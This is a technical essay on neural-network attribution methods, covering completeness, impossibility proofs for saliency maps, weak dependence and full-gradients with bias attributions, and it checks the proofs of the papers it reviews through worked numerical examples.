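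Suppose someone wants to know how a network responds to small changes in one feature of x, and knows the answer is one of two behaviours, such as rising with slope 1 or falling with slope 1. They apply some rule to the map at x to decide which. The rule has one worst-case success rate on networks that rise and another on networks that fall. Flipping a coin gives ½ for each, and always answering "rising" gives 1 and 0. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any complete and linear method and any rule, the two rates add up to at most 1, so in the worst case using the map is no better than guessing without it.

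The proof needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary over an interval wider than the neighbourhood of interest, and some of the baseline must lie inside that interval but outside the neighbourhood. A black baseline meets this condition for a bright pixel, but not for a black one. Second, the class of possible networks must include functions that behave in the chosen way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. Linear models can't, and the standard methods identify their behaviour correctly.

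**The proof.** It is enough to consider networks that depend only on the feature in question.

1. By linearity, the feature gets the score it would get in a network with no other features. By completeness, that score is f(xⱼ) minus the average of f over the baseline.
2. This formula depends on the function's behaviour outside the neighbourhood, through the baseline. By changing the slope out there, one can give the feature any score while leaving its behaviour near x untouched.
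3. One can therefore build a rising network and a falling network with the same map. Any rule must treat them alike. If it answers "rising" with probability p, it is right with probability p on one and 1 − p on the other, and these add up to 1.

For example, take x = 3, a baseline of 0, and the interval from 2 to 4 as the neighbourhood. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 6 − x on that interval, let both functions equal 3 at the baseline, and join the pieces with straight lines from 0 to 2. Both functions output 3 at x = 3, so both get a score of 3 − 3 = 0, but f has a slope of 1 there and g has a slope of −1. If we change the value at the baseline from 3 to 1, both scores become 2 and the slopes at x = 3 stay the same. So a score of zero doesn't mean that the output is insensitive to the feature, and a positive score doesn't mean that raising the feature raises the output.

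The gradient was shown to be incomplete because f and f + 1 have the same gradient but different outputs. Here, f and g have the same additive scores and the same output, but their gradients differ, so the gradient distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input.

A result about the worst case might depend on contrived networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They prove that, at x = 1, the score and the slope differ in sign more than a quarter of the time. With a = 1 and n = 2, for instance, the slope is 1, but the score is −0.75 if the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75.

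However, the result as they state it is too broad. The proof treats the baseline's mean as zero, but the statement doesn't require this. For example, the statement allows a single baseline point at 0.9 with n = 2, and in that case the signs differ for less than 1% of the values of a.

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular (including credit applications and wine chemistry) and three made up of images. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. They then checked whether they could tell from the attribution scores if raising the feature would raise the output on average, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

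SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but not all. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, including the gradient, so the image results are weak evidence against completeness in particular. They may reflect the difficulty of asking about single pixels, which the experiment used as features. The tabular results are better evidence, because there the incomplete methods sometimes succeeded where the complete ones failed.

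The theorem covers a class of networks and doesn't imply that any particular trained network will mislead its users. It also applies only when summing the scores recovers the network's output, so it doesn't cover a map that is complete in Srinivas and Fleuret's broader sense but needs a different decoder.

The rule is also limited to the map at x. Someone who also had the map at a nearby input could answer the question. In the example above, the scores of f at 3.1 and 3 are 0.1 and 0, which shows that f is rising. For g they are −0.1 and 0, so g is falling. The same subtraction makes Integrated Gradients complete with a baseline. But running the network twice is a more direct way to get this number.

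Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network. To find out whether a model responds to a watermark, one can try many values of the watermark's pixels and see whether the output changes. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 runs for a ten-pixel watermark would catch more than 90% of the models that respond, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so the approach suits narrow questions about a few features.

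### Whether the axioms demand too much

Taimeskhanov and Garreau raise a different objection to additive completeness, arguing that together with the sensitivity axiom it leaves too little freedom in choosing the attribution map. If a network depends on a single feature j, sensitivity gives every other feature a score of zero, so completeness gives feature j the whole difference f(xⱼ) − f(x′ⱼ) from the baseline. The two axioms therefore determine the entire map. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same formula in their proof, but they derive it from linearity instead of sensitivity.

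For smooth networks with several features, Taimeskhanov and Garreau also assume linearity, here in the stronger sense that the map of f + λg is the map of f plus λ times the map of g. They show that the scores then equal a gradient multiplied by the input's distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes in the network also have a limited effect on the map, the remainder is at most LDM/2, where L limits how strongly the map responds to those changes, D is the number of features, and M is the network's greatest curvature. They conclude that all methods satisfying these axioms resemble gradient × input and may share its faults, such as a tendency to highlight edges.

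Integrated Gradients can resemble gradient × input only loosely. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3 with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives 2 and gradient × input gives 3. The bound is not very informative for such functions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend their result to ReLU networks by rounding off the bends, but as the rounding gets tighter, the curvature at a bend grows without limit, and so does the bound.

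They also find that small changes to the axioms produce contradictions. One such change is removing the baseline from completeness, as the constant network showed. Another is making sensitivity local, so that a feature scores zero whenever small changes to it near x don't affect the output. Consider a function that outputs 0 when x₁ is negative and 1 otherwise, with a baseline of x₁ = −1. At x₁ = 5, small changes to the input have no effect, so every score must be zero, but completeness requires the scores to add up to 1.

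Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore keep linearity and drop completeness and sensitivity. They first choose scores for the simplest functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, then build the scores of other functions from these by addition. In one version with two features between 0 and 1, the score of x₁ is the network's average output over all values of x₂, and the score of x₂ is the average over all values of x₁.

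These scores do not determine the network's output. Adding (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½) to a network raises its output at (1, 1) by ¼ but leaves every score unchanged, because the term averages to zero over x₁ and over x₂. This version avoids the contradictions by giving up recovery of the output, so it doesn't help anyone who accepts the argument from encoding.

### The reply that contribution is not sensitivity

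Defenders of additive scores can accept these proofs and reply that the scores measure a feature's contribution to the output, which Srinivas and Fleuret call global importance, rather than the output's sensitivity to the feature, which they call local importance. In the example with f and g, both functions output 3 at the baseline x = 0 and at x = 3, so moving the feature from 0 to 3 makes no overall difference, and a score of 0 is correct. The functions slope in opposite directions at x = 3, but one can find that from the gradient.

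The same reply applies to the function that jumps from 0 to 1. Moving x₁ from −1 to 5 raised the output by 1, so x₁ should get a score of 1 even though small changes around 5 have no effect. One number can't always measure both sensitivity, as the local axiom requires, and contribution, as completeness requires.

Bilodeau and colleagues largely agree with this diagnosis. They write that requiring scores to add up to something meaningful is generally not well suited to questions about how the model would behave if the input changed, and they advise people to define their task before choosing a method. The remaining disagreement is about how people use the scores. The cancer study interprets small Shapley values as a lack of effect, and others have used the sign or size of additive scores to decide which features to adjust to make a model's outcomes fairer. A correct account of each feature's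 contribution doesn't justify either practice.

The reply also creates a problem for the argument from encoding. Near x = 3, f computes x and g computes 6 − x, but additive scores are the same for both computations. Someone who thinks that a map should encode the computation behind a decision must therefore ask for a map that reflects the slope as well as the contributions. Srinivas and Fleuret ask for this by requiring weak dependence in addition to completeness.

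## Why one map cannot be both complete and locally constant

The gradient is locally constant, meaning it stays the same throughout a linear region. Srinivas and Fleuret turn this into a requirement called weak dependence, and claim in their Proposition 1 that no saliency map can satisfy both it and completeness. Their proof has a gap, and there is a strange map that satisfies both. But the claim holds for every map that varies continuously with the network's weights and constants.

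### Weak dependence

Suppose a network computes wᵢ · x + bᵢ in its linear region Uᵢ. A saliency method satisfies weak dependence if its map in Uᵢ depends only on wᵢ and bᵢ, and so is the same for every x in that region. Srinivas and Fleuret start from the linear model w · x + b, for which people commonly display the weights w whatever the input is. A piecewise-linear network is a collection of such models, so they ask for one fixed map for each model.

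The gradient is locally constant, but gradient × input isn't. For the network 2x + 10, gradient × input is 6 at x = 3 and 8 at x = 4, although both points lie in the same linear region.

Srinivas and Fleuret also list guided backpropagation and deconvolution, but these meet only half of the definition. Their maps are constant within a region but depend on more than the region's weights and constant. For example, ReLU(x) and 2 · ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) are the same function. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at a ReLU on the backward pass. For positive x, it therefore returns 1 for the first formula and 2 for the second, where it drops the −1.

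Even a method that gives every feature of every network a score of zero satisfies weak dependence, so the property alone can't show that a map measures local importance.

### Input invariance

Srinivas and Fleuret describe weak dependence as a milder form of input invariance, which requires a saliency method to mirror the model's sensitivity to transformations of the input. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) introduced input invariance.

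The test adds the same list of numbers, m, to every input. A second network takes the shifted inputs and cancels the shift by subtracting w · m from the bias of each first-layer unit, where w is that unit's weights. The two networks then give the same output for corresponding inputs, and a saliency method passes if it also produces the same map for both.

Suppose the shift is −1. The input x = 3 becomes x = 2, and the network 2x + 10 becomes 2x + 12, so the output is still 16. The gradient stays at 2, so it passes. Gradient × input changes from 6 to 4, so it fails. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero also fails, but it passes if the baseline moves from 0 to −1 along with the data, because the input is then 3 away from the baseline both before and after the shift.

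Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 98.3% accuracy. The original network took pixel values from 0 to 1, and the shifted one from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation produced identical heatmaps for both networks, while gradient × input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. Integrated Gradients passed when the baseline was a black image, because black is 0 in one encoding and −1 in the other, so the baseline shifted with the input. It failed again when the researchers added a checkered box instead of a uniform shift, and the box appeared in the heatmaps. They also used a drawing of a cat to design a shift to make gradient × input produce a picture of their choosing. This shift did not change the network's answers.

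The shift test compares two networks, whereas weak dependence compares two inputs to the same network. Neither property implies the other. The flat map, which gives every feature the score f(x)/D, passes the shift test because the two networks' outputs are equal, but it varies within a linear region. Conversely, a method that gives the score w + b in networks with one feature is constant in each region but fails the shift test, because it gives 12 for 2x + 10 and 14 for 2x + 12.

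Srinivas and Fleuret seem to be using the general wording of input invariance, that a map should mirror the model's sensitivity. They note that under weak dependence, two separate regions with the same weights and constant can have different maps, which they think violates input invariance. They also suggest that the failures Kindermans and colleagues found may be unavoidable because completeness conflicts with local constancy. The flat map is a counterexample to this suggestion, since it is complete and still passes the shift test.

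### The argument from counting

A method whose scores add up to the output cannot satisfy weak dependence for most networks. If the scores stay the same throughout a region, so does their sum, but the output of most networks varies within a region. The same reasoning applies when the scores add up to the difference between the output and its value at a fixed baseline. This rules out weak dependence for DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, and LRP with the biases' share redistributed.

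Proposition 1 goes further because it covers every possible decoder. Srinivas and Fleuret state it "for any piecewise-linear function f", but the claim is really about saliency methods, which must work for all networks. The proof has four steps.

1. In a linear region U, the network computes w · x + b, which has D weights and one constant, or D + 1 numbers. The map has only D numbers.
2. By weak dependence, the map in U is a function of w and b alone. Since this function turns D + 1 numbers into D, two different linear functions must share a map.
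3. Two different linear functions may agree at some points of U, but they can't agree at all of them. Choose an x in U where their outputs differ.
4. The maps don't vary within U, so they are still equal at this x. The decoder receives the same map and the same input for both functions and returns the same number, which is wrong for at least one.

The score w + b shows why the third step is needed. It is 12 for both 2x + 10 and 3x + 9. At x = 1 both functions output 12, so a decoder could return the right answer for both. At x = 3 the score is still 12, but the outputs are 16 and 18.

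### A map that has both properties

The error is in step 2. A real number has infinitely many digits, so one score can store two numbers. For example, the network 2x + 10 has weight 02 and constant 10 when each is written with two digits. Alternating digits from the weight and the constant gives 0120, or 120. A decoder can separate the digits to recover 2 and 10, then compute 2x + 10 for the given x.

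Suppose this is the small network from earlier, which outputs 2 when x is below −4. There the weight is 0 and the constant is 2, so the score is 02, or 2. The same procedure works for digits after the decimal point, and an extra digit can record the signs. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 1 and 0.999…, so the procedure must always use the one that terminates.)

With D features, the map can give the first D − 1 weights unchanged and encode the last weight and the constant together in the last score. The map depends only on a region's weights and constant, so it stays the same throughout each region. One fixed decoder recovers the output for every network and every input. The map is therefore weakly dependent and complete, which makes Proposition 1 false as stated.

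The trick doesn't even require infinite precision. A 64-bit score has room for a 32-bit weight and a 32-bit constant.

Such a map is useless as an explanation. If the constant in 2x + 10 drops from 10 to 9.99, the score falls from 120 to 29.0909, so nobody could read a feature's importance from the score.

### Continuity closes the gap

We can exclude such maps by requiring that, within a region, the map varies continuously with the weights w and the constant b. The gradient meets this condition because its scores are the weights. Srinivas and Fleuret don't mention continuity, but with this assumption the second step of their proof is correct.

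With one feature, we can plot each linear function wx + b as a point (w, b) in a plane and draw a circle around any point. A continuous map assigns a score to each point on the circle. We then choose two opposite points and subtract one score from the other. If we move both points halfway round the circle, they exchange places, so the difference changes sign. Since the difference varies continuously, it must be zero somewhere on the way, where two opposite points represent different linear functions with the same map. For example, if the score is w + b, the points (3, 9) and (1, 11) on a circle centred at (2, 10) both score 12, so the functions 3x + 9 and x + 11 share a map.

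The circle can have any radius, so every linear function has pairs of very similar functions near it that share a map. Other pairs that share a map are very far apart.

With more features, the missing step follows from invariance of domain, a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1912. Under this theorem, a continuous function between spaces of the same dimension maps open sets to open sets if it is one-to-one, meaning that it never sends two points to the same place. A set is open if every point in it has some room around it in all directions within the set.

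Suppose that a continuous map gave every choice of w and b a different list of D scores. Adding a zero to the end of each list gives a continuous one-to-one function from D + 1 numbers to D + 1 numbers, so by Brouwer's theorem its outputs form an open set. But every output ends in zero, and a nonempty open set would also contain lists with slightly different last entries. This is a contradiction, so two different linear functions must have the same map. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

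Srinivas's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Gradient-based Methods for Deep Model Interpretability*, states the impossibility only for gradient-based saliency methods. This narrower claim has a simpler proof when the method uses only the derivatives with respect to the input. The functions f and f + 1 have the same derivatives but different outputs, so the method gives both the same map, and the map cannot determine the output.

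### The version with a baseline

The map that interleaves digits is also complete with a baseline, because a decoder can recover both outputs and subtract one from the other. So this version of the proposition also needs the continuity assumption.

Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can be both complete and locally constant by considering two networks whose maps match in both the input's region and the baseline's region. If a decoder existed, the two networks would need the same weights in each region, and the difference between their constants would have to be the same in both regions. They observe that this condition on the constants doesn't hold in general.

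The proof also lets the weights and constants of every region vary freely. The resulting function can be discontinuous where neighbouring regions meet, and no ReLU network can compute such a function.

A simpler proof avoids both complications by using networks that are identical near the baseline. With one feature and a baseline of 0, consider the networks

f(x) = (2w + b) · ReLU(x − 1) − (w + b) · ReLU(x − 2).

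For any choice of w and b, this network outputs 0 when x is below 1 and wx + b when x is above 2, and it is continuous in between. If the map varies continuously with w and b, then some two different choices of w and b give the same map above 2. Both networks output 0 near the baseline, so their baseline maps are also the same. The decoder therefore receives the same information about both networks, but their values of f(x) − f(0) differ at some x above 2.

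The earlier examples of the gradient's incompleteness with a baseline, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 2), belong to this family. Both have w = 1, with b = −1 for the first and b = −2 for the second. The proof extends to more features because a ReLU network can equal one linear function on one bounded region and any other linear function on a second, as long as there is a gap between the regions.

There are two exceptions. If the input and the baseline lie in the same region, the constant cancels and the difference in output is w · (x − x₀), which a decoder can compute from the gradient. If a network has no biases, the constant is zero in every region, so D numbers are enough.

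In their paper, Srinivas and Fleuret explain the impossibility by saying that a saliency map can't summarise both the weights and the bias of even a linear model. This is a better explanation than the one in their slides about the paper, where they say that saliency maps fail to capture "complex non-linear interactions within neural networks". The proof doesn't depend on interactions, since the networks above have only one feature.

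### The example against Integrated Gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate the conflict with a function of two features. It equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1, and 0 otherwise. They apply Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of (0, 0), to three points where both features are above 1.

| Point | Output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
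| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 | (3, 1) |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 | (3, 1) |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 | (3, 1) |

The scores vary because the method averages the gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. A quarter of the line to (4, 4) lies where the slope for x₁ is 1, and the other three quarters lie where it is 3. The average slope is therefore 2.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 4 gives a score of 10. Two thirds of the line to (1.5, 1.5) lie where the slope for x₁ is 1, so x₁ scores lower than x₂ at that point.

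All three points have the same gradient, with the output three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂. Yet Integrated Gradients ranks x₂ higher at (1.5, 1.5), the two equally at (2, 2), and x₁ higher at (4, 4). Srinivas and Fleuret call the results at (1.5, 1.5) and (2, 2) counter-intuitive.

A reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper objected that the function isn't continuous and that a continuous one, like a ReLU network, would be more convincing. At (2, 1), for example, the function is 0, but it jumps to about 7 as soon as x₂ rises above 1. The scores in the table are correct because all three points lie on the diagonal, where the function has no break. Away from the diagonal, Integrated Gradients isn't additively complete for this function, because it uses only slopes and misses the jumps. At (2, 1.5), the scores are 3 and 2.75, which add up to 5.75, while the output is 7.5. The published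 conference version of the paper still uses this function.

The example is easy to repair, however. The following function doesn't appear in the paper, but it is continuous and a ReLU network can compute it:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1).

The modified function equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. It differs from the original only where one feature is above 1 and the other is not. Since the lines to the three points never enter those areas, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as before.

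The repaired function also makes the scores easier to judge, because it is the sum of a part that depends only on x₁ and a part that depends only on x₂. At (1.5, 1.5), the x₁ part is 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the x₂ part is 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, which are the Integrated Gradients scores. Setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by 2.5 and setting x₂ to zero would lower it by 3.5, in either order. Because the features don't interact, the usual disagreements about how to share credit between them don't arise.

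Suppose one job pays $1 for the first hour and $3 for each hour after that, while another pays $3 for the first hour and $1 for each hour after that. After an hour and a half at each, a worker has earned $2.50 from the first job and $3.50 from the second, even though the first now pays more per hour. After four hours at each, the first job has also paid more in total.

So the scores are counter-intuitive only if one reads them as measures of sensitivity. The example shows that Integrated Gradients violates weak dependence, but not that it measures contributions wrongly. The example is still a useful warning, because a heatmap doesn't indicate whether it displays contribution or sensitivity. Someone using the map at (1.5, 1.5) to raise the output might well choose to increase x₂, which would have a third of the effect of increasing x₁.

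### Whether maps should be locally constant

Another reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper doubted that weak dependence is desirable. A map that is constant within each region can change only by jumping at the boundaries between regions, so a tiny change in the input can change the explanation a great deal. The reviewer found such jumps unintuitive, even if weak dependence makes them necessary.

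The small network 2 · ReLU(x + 4) + 2 has a jump of this kind at x = −4. If x rises from −4.01 to −3.99, the output changes only from 2 to 2.02, but the gradient changes from 0 to 2 and the region's constant changes from 2 to 10. These two changes cancel at the boundary, where 2 · (−4) + 10 = 2, so the output does not jump, but a map that accurately gives the weight or the constant of each region must.

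SmoothGrad reduces the problem by averaging over noisy copies of the input. At x = −4, about half of the copies fall on each side of the boundary, so the score is about 1, and it changes gradually as x moves. But the averaged map is no longer constant within a region, so it doesn't satisfy weak dependence. It also gives the wrong slope near the boundary, where the true slope is either 0 or 2.

The best reason to accept the jumps is that the network's sensitivity changes abruptly at a boundary, so a map that changes smoothly there must misstate it on at least one side. Weak dependence also suits a map meant to describe the rule the network applies. If the network computes the same weighted sum for two inputs, the description should be the same for both. As Bilodeau and colleagues proved, additive scores can't reliably show how the output responds to small changes, whereas the gradient can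 if the changes are small enough.

This defence has a practical weakness, which is that it only covers very small changes to the input. The gradient describes the network exactly only within the current linear region. If that region is tiny, any change big enough to interest a user may cross several boundaries, and the average gradient over nearby inputs may predict the effect of that change better than the exact gradient does.

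Weak dependence also prevents a map from showing how the input differs from a baseline. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has weight 0 and constant 1 in the region containing x = 2. The network 1 − 0 · ReLU(1 − x), which outputs 1 everywhere, has the same weight and constant in that region, so any weakly dependent method must give both networks the same map at x = 2. If the method scores features that a network ignores as zero, it must score x as zero in both, even though raising x from 0 to 2 increases the first network's output by 1.

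Weak dependence is therefore a reasonable requirement for maps that measure sensitivity, but not for maps that measure contribution. Srinivas and Fleuret measure both by using more than D numbers. But full-gradients, their solution and the method the reviewer was criticising, still satisfies weak dependence and so still has the jumps. For example, in the DeepLIFT paper's unit ReLU(x − 10), the contributions of the input and the bias both jump at x = 10.

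## Full-gradients, a set of maps that recovers the output

For an input with D features, the network's function on a linear region has D weights and one constant, but a saliency map has only D entries. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore use a larger explanation, full-gradients. It consists of the gradient, with one entry per input feature, and the bias-gradients, with one entry for each of the network's F biases, for a total of D + F numbers.

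### Completeness for a set of maps

Srinivas and Fleuret define completeness for a single map and then apply the word to full-gradients without restating it. To restate it, let E(f, x) be everything that a method returns for the network f at the input x, however many maps that is. The set is complete if there exists a decoder φ such that

φ(E(f, x), x) = f(x) for all f and x.

The decoder receives the whole set, so no map in it has to be complete on its own. For the network 2x + 10 at x = 3, neither the gradient of 2 nor the constant of 10 determines the output, but together they give 2 · 3 + 10 = 16.

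The gradient and the region's constant are enough for every piecewise-linear network. The decoder multiplies each weight by its feature, adds the products, and adds the constant. Both the gradient and the constant stay the same throughout a region and depend only on w and b, so this set satisfies weak dependence and completeness with D + 1 numbers. No smaller set is enough if the scores must vary continuously with w and b. The constant can be computed as f(x) − ∇ₓf · x, where ∇ₓf is the gradient. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, describe an entire network this way, as an equivalent set of linear classifiers.

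Full-gradients therefore contain more than is needed to recover the output. They split the single constant into F bias-gradients, so the case for them depends on what we can learn from this breakdown.

### Biases as inputs

The derivation starts with a ReLU network that has no biases. If k is positive, then ReLU(kz) = k · ReLU(z). Multiplying the input by k therefore multiplies every unit's output by k, layer after layer, and f(kx) = k · f(x). Now let k be slightly more than 1, say 1 + ε. The output grows by ε · f(x). But each feature has grown by ε times its own value, so according to the gradient the output grows by ε · ∇ₓf · x. These are the same growth, so

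f(x) = ∇ₓf · x.

To allow biases, Srinivas and Fleuret give each bias an extra input that always equals 1, and treat the bias as the weight on that input. A unit that used to compute w · h + b now computes w · h + b · 1, which is the same number. The enlarged network has D + F inputs and no biases, so the formula above applies to it. Each extra input contributes its value, 1, times the derivative of the output with respect to it. Raising the extra input by a small δ has the same effect as raising the bias by bδ, so this derivative is b times the derivative with respect to the bias. The formula becomes

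f(x) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b.

The bias-gradients are the F separate products in the second term. In the network 2 · ReLU(x + 4) + 2 at x = 3, the gradient with respect to the input is 2, so the input contributes 2 · 3 = 6. The gradient with respect to the hidden bias is also 2, so that bias contributes 2 · 4 = 8, and the output bias contributes 1 · 2 = 2. These contributions sum to 16, which is the network's output.

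Full-gradients include the input gradient without multiplying it by x, but they multiply each bias derivative by its bias. This difference lets them combine completeness with local constancy. The decoder has x, so it can multiply the gradient by x itself, and the gradient can stay constant within a region. The decoder doesn't have the biases, so if the set contained unmultiplied bias derivatives, f and f + 1 would get the same explanation, because the derivative with respect to the output bias is 1 in both. Multiplying by the biases distinguishes f from f + 1 and keeps the scores constant within a region, since a bias is the same for every input and its derivative depends only on which ReLUs are on.

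Treating biases as inputs predates full-gradients, as a reviewer of Srinivas and Fleuret's paper pointed out. In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues showed that LRP gives the same scores as gradient × input in piecewise-linear networks if each unit's total includes its bias. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, proved the same result with the biases represented by an input neuron whose activation is always 1. LRP divides a unit's score by the unit's total. At the output the two are equal, so they cancel and leave each weight times its input. Repeating this through the layers produces gradient × input, with the bias neuron receiving its own share of the score.

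The DeepLIFT paper's example of ReLU(x − 10) also gives the bias a score of −10. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge some of this work in their published version but add that it did not turn the observation into an attribution method. The reviewer considered the new part to be the extension to "implicit" biases, which the network does not store as bias parameters. The bias neuron has remained a convention. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021), for example, uses one to write the rules of LRP.

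### What the breakdown adds

The function that repaired the example against Integrated Gradients has two hidden units, each with a bias of −1:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2 · ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 · ReLU(x₂ − 1).

At (1.5, 0.5), only the first ReLU is on. The gradient with respect to the inputs is (3, 3), so the inputs contribute 4.5 + 1.5 = 6. The gradient with respect to the first unit's bias is 2, so that bias contributes 2 · (−1) = −2. The second unit's bias contributes nothing because that unit is off. The total is 4. The table compares this point with one where both ReLUs are off and one where both are on.

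| Point | Gradient | From the inputs | From the first bias | From the second bias | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 3) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 3) | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (3, 1) | 6 | −2 | 2 | 6 |

The region's constant is 0 in both the first row and the last, so it doesn't distinguish the two cases. The breakdown shows that neither bias contributes in the first row, while in the last row the biases contribute −2 and 2, which cancel.

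In an image network, parts of the breakdown also correspond to locations in the image. A convolutional layer slides a small filter across the image and adds the same bias at every position. The output's sensitivity to that bias can vary by position, so a single bias yields a map of bias-gradients. Each entry in the map belongs to a unit that depends on only a patch of the image, and Srinivas and Fleuret address the problem of the bicycle wheel by interpreting the entry as the importance of that patch.

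Biases can carry information about an image because the image determines which of them reach the output. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that a network can correctly classify more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images from the region's constants alone. Guessing among the 100 classes would get about 1% right.

A bias-gradient is a poor measure of how much a neuron matters. In the network 2 · ReLU(x) + 10, the hidden unit has a bias of zero, so its bias-gradient is zero. Yet at x = 3, that unit supplies 6 of the output of 16. The bias-gradient measures only what the unit's bias contributes to the output and leaves out the rest of the signal that passes through the unit.

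Grabska-Barwińska (2020), in *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, uses the activity of hidden units instead. For any layer, the output also equals the sum of each unit's activity times the derivative of the output with respect to that activity, plus the bias-gradients of the later layers. For 2 · ReLU(x + 4) + 2 at x = 3, starting at the hidden layer, the hidden unit contributes 7 · 2 = 14 and the output bias contributes 2. A network with L layers has L + 1 such decompositions, counting the one that starts at the input. Srinivas and Fleuret had believed that full-gradients were the only exact representation of a network's output other than the usual layer-by-layer computation.

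Still, only the decomposition that starts at the input allows local constancy in general. The decoder has x but not the hidden activities, so a set that starts at a hidden layer must include products like the 14, which change as x moves within a region.

Grabska-Barwińska retrained the image network ResNet-50 without biases, so that the input scores alone added up to the output. The network's best saliency maps did not improve, and she concludes that completeness is not essential for interpretability.

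### The saturation example

Many methods use a baseline to deal with saturation, as with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at x = 2. Srinivas and Fleuret object that the scores then depend on the choice of baseline, and argue that it is better to give scores to the biases as well.

The function has two biases, both equal to 1, one at the output and one inside the ReLU. At x = 2 the ReLU is off, so the inner bias contributes 0 and the output bias contributes 1. The input contributes its gradient times its value, 0 · 2 = 0. The total is 1, which equals the function's output.

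The full-gradient maps recover the output but don't show whether x had any effect on it. The network 1 − 0 · ReLU(1 − x) ignores x, yet it gets the same scores at x = 2 as 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In the latter network, the output bias also scores 1 at x = 0, where the output is 0.

Comparing full-gradients at two inputs shows the effect of x. Between x = 0 and x = 2, the gradient changes from 1 to 0 and the inner bias's score changes from −1 to 0, which raises the output from 0 to 1. But this comparison still requires choosing a baseline, here x = 0.

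### Implicit biases

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of a layer's activity. After training, such a layer computes

y = γ(z − μ)/σ + β = (γ/σ)z + (β − γμ/σ),

where γ and β are trained parameters and μ and σ are fixed averages collected during training. The layer is a weight times its input plus a constant, so the formula for full-gradients applies if one counts the whole constant as a bias. The part that comes from μ is an implicit bias. With γ = 2, σ = 4, μ = 6 and β = 1, the layer computes 0.5z − 2, in which the explicit bias is 1 and the implicit bias is −3.

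Srinivas and Fleuret report that implicit biases are often much larger than explicit ones in practical networks. Grabska-Barwińska's survey of more than 20 image classifiers is consistent with this. Setting the biases to zero ruined the accuracy of the networks that used batch normalisation, but only one of the networks without it lost more than 1%.

Smooth activation functions also have implicit biases. Near any particular z, a smooth function σ(z) is close to a straight line, and one can write its value as

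σ(z) = σ′(z) · z + b_σ,

where b_σ is whatever the slope leaves out. For a ReLU, b_σ is zero on both sides of the bend. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), equals about 0.88 at z = 2 and has a slope of about 0.105. The slope times z is 0.21, so the implicit bias is about 0.67. At z = 0 it is 0.5, and at z = −2 it is about 0.33. Because it changes with z, the bias-gradients of a sigmoid network vary with every change in the input. They recover the output but are no longer locally constant.

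A further objection to this extension is that it makes completeness automatic. Srinivas and Fleuret call anything the input-gradient doesn't account for an implicit bias, so the parts add up to the output by definition. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6 and gradient × input is 18, so the implicit bias is −9, although the function has no bias. The same procedure would work even with random numbers in place of the gradient, since one could multiply them by the features, subtract the total from the output, and call the remainder a bias.

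For ReLU networks, by contrast, the equation is a theorem about the network's actual biases. One can compute every term without knowing the output, and the sum will not match the output if the code has missed a bias. The reference implementation, Idiap's *Full-Gradient Saliency Maps*, checks the sum when it loads a network.

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, count only a network's real biases, so their version of completeness can fail when the output doesn't scale in proportion to the input and biases. The derivation relies on this scaling, which holds for a ReLU network: multiplying the input and all the biases by k also multiplies the output by k. The product of two such networks is multiplied by k², so the formula returns 2f(x). The ratio of two such networks doesn't change, so the formula returns 0. For example, (2x + 10)/(x + 1) equals 4 at x = 3, but the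 input contributes −1.5, the 10 contributes 2.5 and the 1 contributes −1, for a total of 0.

Transformers, the architecture of most current language models and many image models, contain many products and ratios. One of their standard components, layer normalisation, divides activations by their standard deviation, and Mehri and colleagues prove that the formula gives almost zero for it. On 100 photographs and seven vision transformers, the sum of the input and bias terms differed from the output by 11.0 on average, more than the 8.3 for gradient × input without the biases.

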